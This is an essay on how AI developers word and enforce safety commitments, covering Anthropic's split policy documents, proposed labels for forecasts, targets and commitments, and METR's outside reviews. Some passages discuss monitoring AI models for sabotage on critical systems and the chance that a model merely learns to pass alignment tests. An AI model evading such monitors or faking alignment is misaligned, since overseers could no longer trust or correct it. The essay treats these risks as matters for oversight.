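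A company without an auditor on 1 January will have broken a commitment, but the accord carries no penalty. The company would face more legal risk if it falsely claimed to have complied. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken privacy promises as a deceptive practice, and it could try the same approach with safety promises that matter to customers. The accord's deadline for hiring auditors falls a year before Illinois begins to require audits, so companies that meet it will have had some practice by then.

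On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own forecasts that AI could threaten humanity.

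The nonprofits don't need to show that those leaders promised anything. A warning can be evidence that a company knew about a danger and carried on, just as a car maker's internal memo about faulty brakes could be. But a warning that AI could threaten humanity is a forecast, often about the whole industry, and it doesn't prove that a particular model is dangerous. Private plaintiffs under the unfair competition law must also show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the harm they fear hasn't happened.

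Even an unsuccessful suit could make executives more guarded. If plaintiffs cite frank warnings in a complaint, lawyers will advise executives to stay silent. Rules on misleading statements partly counter this, because a company may break them by publicly playing down a risk it privately considers serious. But these rules do more to prevent false reassurance than to encourage companies to volunteer forecasts.

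### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

Liability could likewise discourage binding commitments. A company that may be fined for breaking a promise can avoid the fine by not making the promise, by changing "will" to "aim", or by putting the promise in a document that the law doesn't cover. Anthropic is a good test of this because it has kept its voluntary policy separate from its legally required framework since December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect.

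When Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, it said the framework would serve "for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. In the current version of the policy, Anthropic says it wants to keep the document focused on its most central measures "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face".

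Anthropic also keeps its policy separate from its legal framework because SB 53 and the policy define "catastrophic risk" differently. SB 53's definition includes a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's policy uses the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. A single document covering both meanings would either clutter the policy with lesser dangers or leave gaps in the legal framework.

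Anthropic's current policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research. In July 2026, Anthropic described its compliance framework as also covering cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. The compliance framework is therefore broader in some respects, which would be surprising if Anthropic had simply wanted to promise regulators as little as possible.

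But the separation makes promises that go beyond the law harder to enforce. If Anthropic makes such a promise only in its voluntary policy, the attorney general can't easily claim that the company has failed to comply with its legal framework. OpenAI adopted the same arrangement in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) says its Frontier Governance Framework shows how its practices fit emerging legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go further.

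The companies' labels may not settle which documents the law makes binding. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and a voluntary policy could also meet that definition. An attorney general could argue that a company has one legal framework spread over two documents. Anthropic would reply that the statute requires it to publish "a" framework and that it has clearly identified which document that is. This reply is probably the stronger argument, especially since Anthropic expressly declines in its voluntary policy to adopt any statutory definition of catastrophic risk. But Anthropic also concedes there that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements," which gives the attorney general's argument some support.

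None of this proves that fear of liability caused the separation. thezvi has suspected a legal motive behind the wording of Anthropic's roadmap goals, but a $1 million penalty is a weak reason for the company to restructure its safety documents. If Anthropic thought it had a 10 per cent chance of breaking a particular promise, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. The risk of an official finding or a larger European penalty is a more plausible motive. Convenience is too, since a company that has to satisfy several governments may reasonably want one document for its lawyers and another for its researchers.

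Voluntary promises can also lead to stricter law. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it cited the frameworks that major developers had already published, and the act requires companies to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". Williams and Freund likewise describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and Europe. A developer that expects its next promise to become a legal duty for all developers might promise less to avoid the burden, or more to impose it on its rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* announcement counts the spread of such requirements as a success, which suggests the company would welcome at least some of them.

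In December 2025 Anthropic wrote that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly", referring to the transparency practices that the law had made compulsory. Two months later it dropped its pledge to pause, which was in its voluntary policy. Putting the pledge in the compliance framework would have made little difference to that decision, because the law would have required only a new version and a published justification, and Anthropic provided both. But if Anthropic had kept the pledge in the framework and trained the next model anyway, the attorney general could have taken it to court.

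## How a safety plan could keep the three apart

State laws hold developers to their published frameworks but let them choose the wording. A company could therefore do much to clarify what it has promised by labeling every statement about the future as a forecast, a target or a commitment, and adding the details readers need to judge it.

### What each label requires

| Label | Details the developer adds |
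|---|---|
| Forecast | A probability, a date and a resolution criterion |
| Target | An owner, a date and the chance of success |
| Commitment | A trigger, an addressee, permitted exceptions, a procedure for release and a consequence |

People need details to score a forecast or interpret a missed target. Each target has a named post-holder who must explain the result. Karnofsky thinks public goals work partly because missing them is embarrassing, but no individual is embarrassed when the goal belongs to a whole company. The stated chance of success shows how ambitious the target was. Missing a target with a 40 per cent chance is ordinary, while missing several at 95 per cent suggests that managers don't understand their own projects.

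A commitment needs the most detail because breaking it can wrong someone. The trigger is the date or event that brings it into force, and the addressee is whoever may complain about a breach, such as customers, employees or a regulator. The plan should list exceptions from the start, because a developer that adds them later will add whichever ones it needs at the time. The release procedure states who can end the obligation and how much warning they must give. The consequence is what the developer will do if it breaks the commitment, such as withdrawing a model or paying for an outside investigation. A developer that chooses its own penalty may choose a light one, but outsiders can at least check whether the developer carried it out.

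A sentence about what the developer will do should count as a commitment by default if it has no label. Staff would then have a reason to choose the label before publication, when they don't yet know which reading will suit the company. Courts often treat contracts similarly, reading an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it.

Each forecast, target and commitment should appear in full only once, in a numbered register, and other documents should cite it by number. This would have kept Anthropic from describing one monitoring project in three ways on different pages. Anthropic could label the five open goals in its roadmap in an afternoon, though its policy and Risk Reports would take longer.

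Labels on statements about the future don't help when a description of the present is wrong or incomplete. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, those filters didn't run on a large body of conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this, and learned of it because Anthropic disclosed it in its August Risk Report. A description of a safeguard should therefore include a date and a scope, such as "on all public products, but not on contractors' accounts, as of 15 July".

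### Shall, should and may

Engineers who write technical standards had a similar problem with verbs and partly solved it by giving them fixed meanings. Scott Bradner (1997) did this for internet standards in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, usually called RFC 2119. "MUST" and "SHALL" mark an absolute requirement. "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, which people may depart from for a valid reason once they have weighed the implications. "MAY" marks something as optional. Readers couldn't tell whether a lower-case "should" counted, so in 2017 RFC 8174 restricted the special meanings to words in capitals.

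Under the drafting rules of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), writers use "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations, "may" for permission and "can" for possibility. They use "must" only for obligations from outside the standard, such as laws. Requirements have to be objectively verifiable, and a standard's introduction can't contain any.

These conventions would settle several of the ambiguities in current plans. OpenAI put its order to "halt further development" under a heading about guidelines, and a "SHALL" or "SHOULD" would show whether it meant a requirement or a recommendation. If Google DeepMind's plan had used "SHOULD", the newsletter that credited the company with committing to a higher security standard would probably have written "recommends". ISO's rules would have kept Meta's rule out of the introduction, so Meta couldn't have worded it weakly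 there and firmly in the details.

But fixed verbs wouldn't have prevented the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because "SHALL" makes a rule binding without clarifying its conditions. OpenAI and its critics agreed that the safeguards were compulsory under certain conditions, but disagreed about what those conditions were.

The conventions also lack a word for a forecast or a target. A standard specifies what a compliant product does, so it has little need for estimates of when somebody will finish building one. A standards committee writes rules for many companies, but an AI developer writes its own and can change "SHALL" to "SHOULD" before a difficult release. Developers could benefit from using these verbs in their commitments, but they would still need the labels and a release procedure.

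### "Eyes on everything", rewritten

Anthropic plans to keep "comprehensive" central records of its "critical" AI development activities. People could disagree about what both words mean, so a rewrite needs to make them measurable. In the version below, the italicized numbers and terms were added for illustration.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Definition | *Coverage* is the share of *systems on our critical list* whose activity goes into central records that AI *has searched in the past 24 hours*. *An outside reviewer approved the list on 15 December 2026 and will publish the coverage figure on 2 January 2027.* |
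| Forecast | There is *an 80 per cent* chance that coverage will be *at least 95 per cent* on 1 January 2027, *by the reviewer's count*. |
| Target | We aim for coverage of *100 per cent* by 1 January 2027. *The head of security* owns this target, and *the team gives it a 40 per cent chance*. |
| Commitment | *From 1 January 2027, we will not let AI models do* large-scale, fully autonomous research *on any critical system without coverage. We owe this to our employees and the public. In a security emergency we may make an exception for up to 72 hours if we tell the reviewer at once. Only the Long-Term Benefit Trust can release us, after publishing its reasons 60 days ahead. If we break this commitment, we will stop the work and publish an account within 14 days.* |

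The commitment is invented except for the phrase "large-scale, fully autonomous research", which comes from the part of Anthropic's policy that determines which internal models a Risk Report must cover.

This version promises something the company controls. If the monitoring is late, Anthropic can still meet the commitment by keeping its AI researchers out of the systems that the monitoring doesn't yet reach. The research teams would then have a reason to help finish the monitoring, which they lack when a missed target delays nothing else. A more literal rewrite would promise the finished system by 1 January, but a team that gives itself a 40 per cent chance of finishing by then would expect to break that promise.

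Suppose the critical list has 200 systems and the monitoring covers 194 of them on 1 January.

194 ÷ 200 = 97%

The forecast has come true, because coverage is above 95 per cent. Anthropic has missed the target by six systems, and the head of security has to explain why. Whether Anthropic has kept the commitment depends on what its AI models do on those six systems. A percentage treats all systems alike, so the six could include the ones where sabotage would do the most damage. The commitment protects against that in a way that the forecast and the target don't.

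With the present wording, a reader who opened the roadmap on 2 January 2027 might find no new entry. Anthropic has reported the result of each closed goal between one and 19 days after the goal's final deadline, except for the red-teaming goal, which it finished early. If an entry did appear and described the goal as "broadly achieved", the reader would have no measure to check that against.

The rewritten version would give the reader more to check, though not everything.

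| Statement | What anybody could check on 2 January | What only staff or an outside reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Whether the published figure is at least 95 per cent | Whether the reviewer counted correctly |
| Target | Whether the figure is 100 per cent, and who must explain a shortfall | Whether the list left out awkward systems |
| Commitment | Whether Anthropic has announced an exception, a release or a breach | Whether AI models did research on systems without coverage |

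An announcement that Anthropic had made no exceptions would prove little by itself. Somebody independent would have to look at the records.

### The pieces that already exist

Anthropic has already adopted several parts of this design. It states its confidence in some roadmap goals, and it explained that it had "moderate confidence" in the red-teaming goal because it had a promising technical path, but progress on a research problem is hard to predict. This explanation would have helped readers interpret a failure. A number in place of "moderate" would also have let them compare the company's confidence with its results across many goals.

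Anthropic's archive keeps the old wording of goals, with their dates, so outsiders can compare the company's account of a shortfall, such as the one on the Constitution goal, with what it first set out to do. Anthropic archives a goal once it has completed or "meaningfully modified" it, so the company decides which edits are important enough to preserve. A register that kept every version would remove that discretion with almost no extra work.

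The change log in the Responsible Scaling Policy is less consistent in how much detail it gives. For version 3.4, Anthropic explained five fairly technical changes, one of them at length. The entry for version 3.0, in which Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, is two sentences that call the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and refer readers to a separate summary. Anthropic explained the change at length elsewhere, but the log itself should list each commitment that a new version withdraws, with more detail when the company withdraws more.

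Each year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its policy's "main procedural commitments". Someone has to decide which sentences in the policy are commitments and which of those are the main ones, and a register would settle both questions before the review. The policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to publish the review's results, so outsiders may not learn which commitments the reviewer tested.

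The rules for outside reviews of Risk Reports are stronger. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. The reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on its reasoning and on whether its redactions from the public version are reasonable. They must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise. The main weakness is that Anthropic must arrange such a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that Anthropic itself has judged highly capable.

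These reviews can change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions to the report. It also listed the differences, so readers could see what METR had thought before Anthropic responded.

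### What METR could and could not verify

METR's October 2026 review is a good test of how far an outsider can get with documents alone. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

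They could check whether Anthropic's evidence, as the company described it, supported its conclusions. They could also compare the public and internal versions of the report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who had judged progress towards "eyes on everything" from the published report alone would have been too optimistic.

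They couldn't check whether the evidence was accurate or complete, because Anthropic had selected it and written it up. If the report had claimed that monitoring covered 97 per cent of critical systems, they could have asked whether 97 per cent was enough but couldn't have counted the systems.

Under the terms of the review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments, so this review seems to have been candid. But when a company has a veto, readers see only the reviews it allowed and can't tell how many it blocked. A company could address this by announcing each review when it commissions it, so that people would notice if one never appeared.

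METR got deeper access for its next assessment, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it could publish less of what it saw. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), published in November, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It therefore had to ask readers to trust its judgement, whereas the October reviewers, who saw far less, could publish all of their findings.

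METR reports that even with full access, it found several plausible interpretations of much of the redacted evidence, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

One disagreement was over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was considerable, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the internal version. Its best guess there was slightly under two, and it thought this was more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

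The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic could have written "probably a little under 2, with perhaps a 40 per cent chance that it is higher" (the 40 per cent is an invented figure). That would have told competitors almost nothing about its methods, so the need for secrecy doesn't explain the flatter wording. A rule requiring a probability for every judgement about a threshold would have closed this gap without disclosing any redacted material.

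Anthropic hopes that the employee-like access it began giving METR in October will let evaluators understand Anthropic's systems about as well as Anthropic does. With that access, METR could count the monitored systems itself and check what AI models had been doing on the unmonitored ones. It could answer most of the questions in the right-hand column of the table above, and the public would need only those answers.

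### Objections

One objection is that a developer that chose its own labels could call everything a target. Readers could still count its commitments. In Anthropic's policy, for example, the row on automated research would show four targets and one commitment, to publish Risk Reports with outside review. A customer or legislator could then ask why Anthropic promised so little there. Legislators could also require every developer to commit to a few things it controls, such as testing before release and giving notice before it weakens a rule. Without such a requirement, the objection is largely right. Companies that dropped their climate targets suffered almost no consequences, and a developer whose customers don't read safety plans could label everything a target without suffering any.

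Numbers may also give a false impression of precision. A team that writes "40 per cent" may really mean "somewhere between 30 and 50". But small errors do little harm. If the true chance is 50 per cent, a forecast of 40 per cent adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score:

(0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01

The developer can also publish a range, or define the words it uses for likelihood. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66 per cent. Anthropic's August Risk Report already uses terms from "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely", so publishing a range for each would be a small change.

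This reply works for engineering projects, because a team usually has some idea of whether it will finish on time. It works much less well for the chance that people lose control of AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of that risk "nascent" and argues that talk of verifying and auditing companies is premature, because companies don't make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. It is hard to put confident limits on the risk even a few months ahead, or to tell whether a model that does well on alignment tests is aligned or has only learned to pass them.

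Labels would help structure a plan's claims but wouldn't fix the immature science behind them. When the science behind a risk is immature, a developer should publish its evidence and the disagreements among its staff along with any number, because readers may otherwise mistake a guess for a measurement.

Lawyers may object that plaintiffs could quote a clear commitment against the company. Critics say companies already try to limit what the law can hold them to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts an exchange in which Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that Anthropic's legal compliance framework was weaker than its voluntary policy and contained no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Dario Amodei defended both the framework and the rewritten policy as necessary for flexibility. The invented commitment on monitoring concerns internal use, so if Calvin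 is right, Anthropic has kept promises of this sort out of the compliance framework, the document a state can most easily enforce.

Amodei's concern is reasonable, but a company can get flexibility from stated exceptions and a release procedure, which readers can take into account from the start. Vague wording is also a poor legal defence, because a plaintiff can argue that an ambiguous "will" was a promise. A plain "target" label makes that argument much harder. Labels would therefore reduce a company's legal risk on most of its statements and increase it only on the few it intends as commitments. Because of that added risk, a cautious lawyer will advise making fewer commitments. Legislators could reduce this incentive to commit to less by limiting penalties for companies that promptly report their own breaches, but they can't remove it without making the commitments worthless.

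Disclosure could help rivals and attackers too. Anthropic withholds parts of its roadmap to protect intellectual property and to avoid revealing too much about its defences. The labels would reveal very little to a competitor, even if they showed that a monitoring project is a target with a 40 per cent chance of success. A coverage figure is more sensitive, because an attacker could learn from it that some systems are unmonitored, but the company can publish the figure without naming those systems.

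Capability forecasts are the hardest case, since they can reveal what a company is training and when it expects to finish. A developer could seal such a forecast by publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code calculated from the exact text. When the developer released the text a year later, anyone could recalculate the code and confirm that not a word had changed. The developer would also have to announce in advance how many forecasts it had sealed and when it would open them, because otherwise it could reveal only the ones that came true.

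Sealing a forecast would let outsiders score the developer without helping its competitors, but governments and the public couldn't use the forecast to prepare until it was unsealed. In the meantime, the developer could show it to a regulator or an evaluator, as signatories to the European code already do with their estimates. Everyone else would have to rely on those readers to warn them, and the developer's terms would have to allow the warning.
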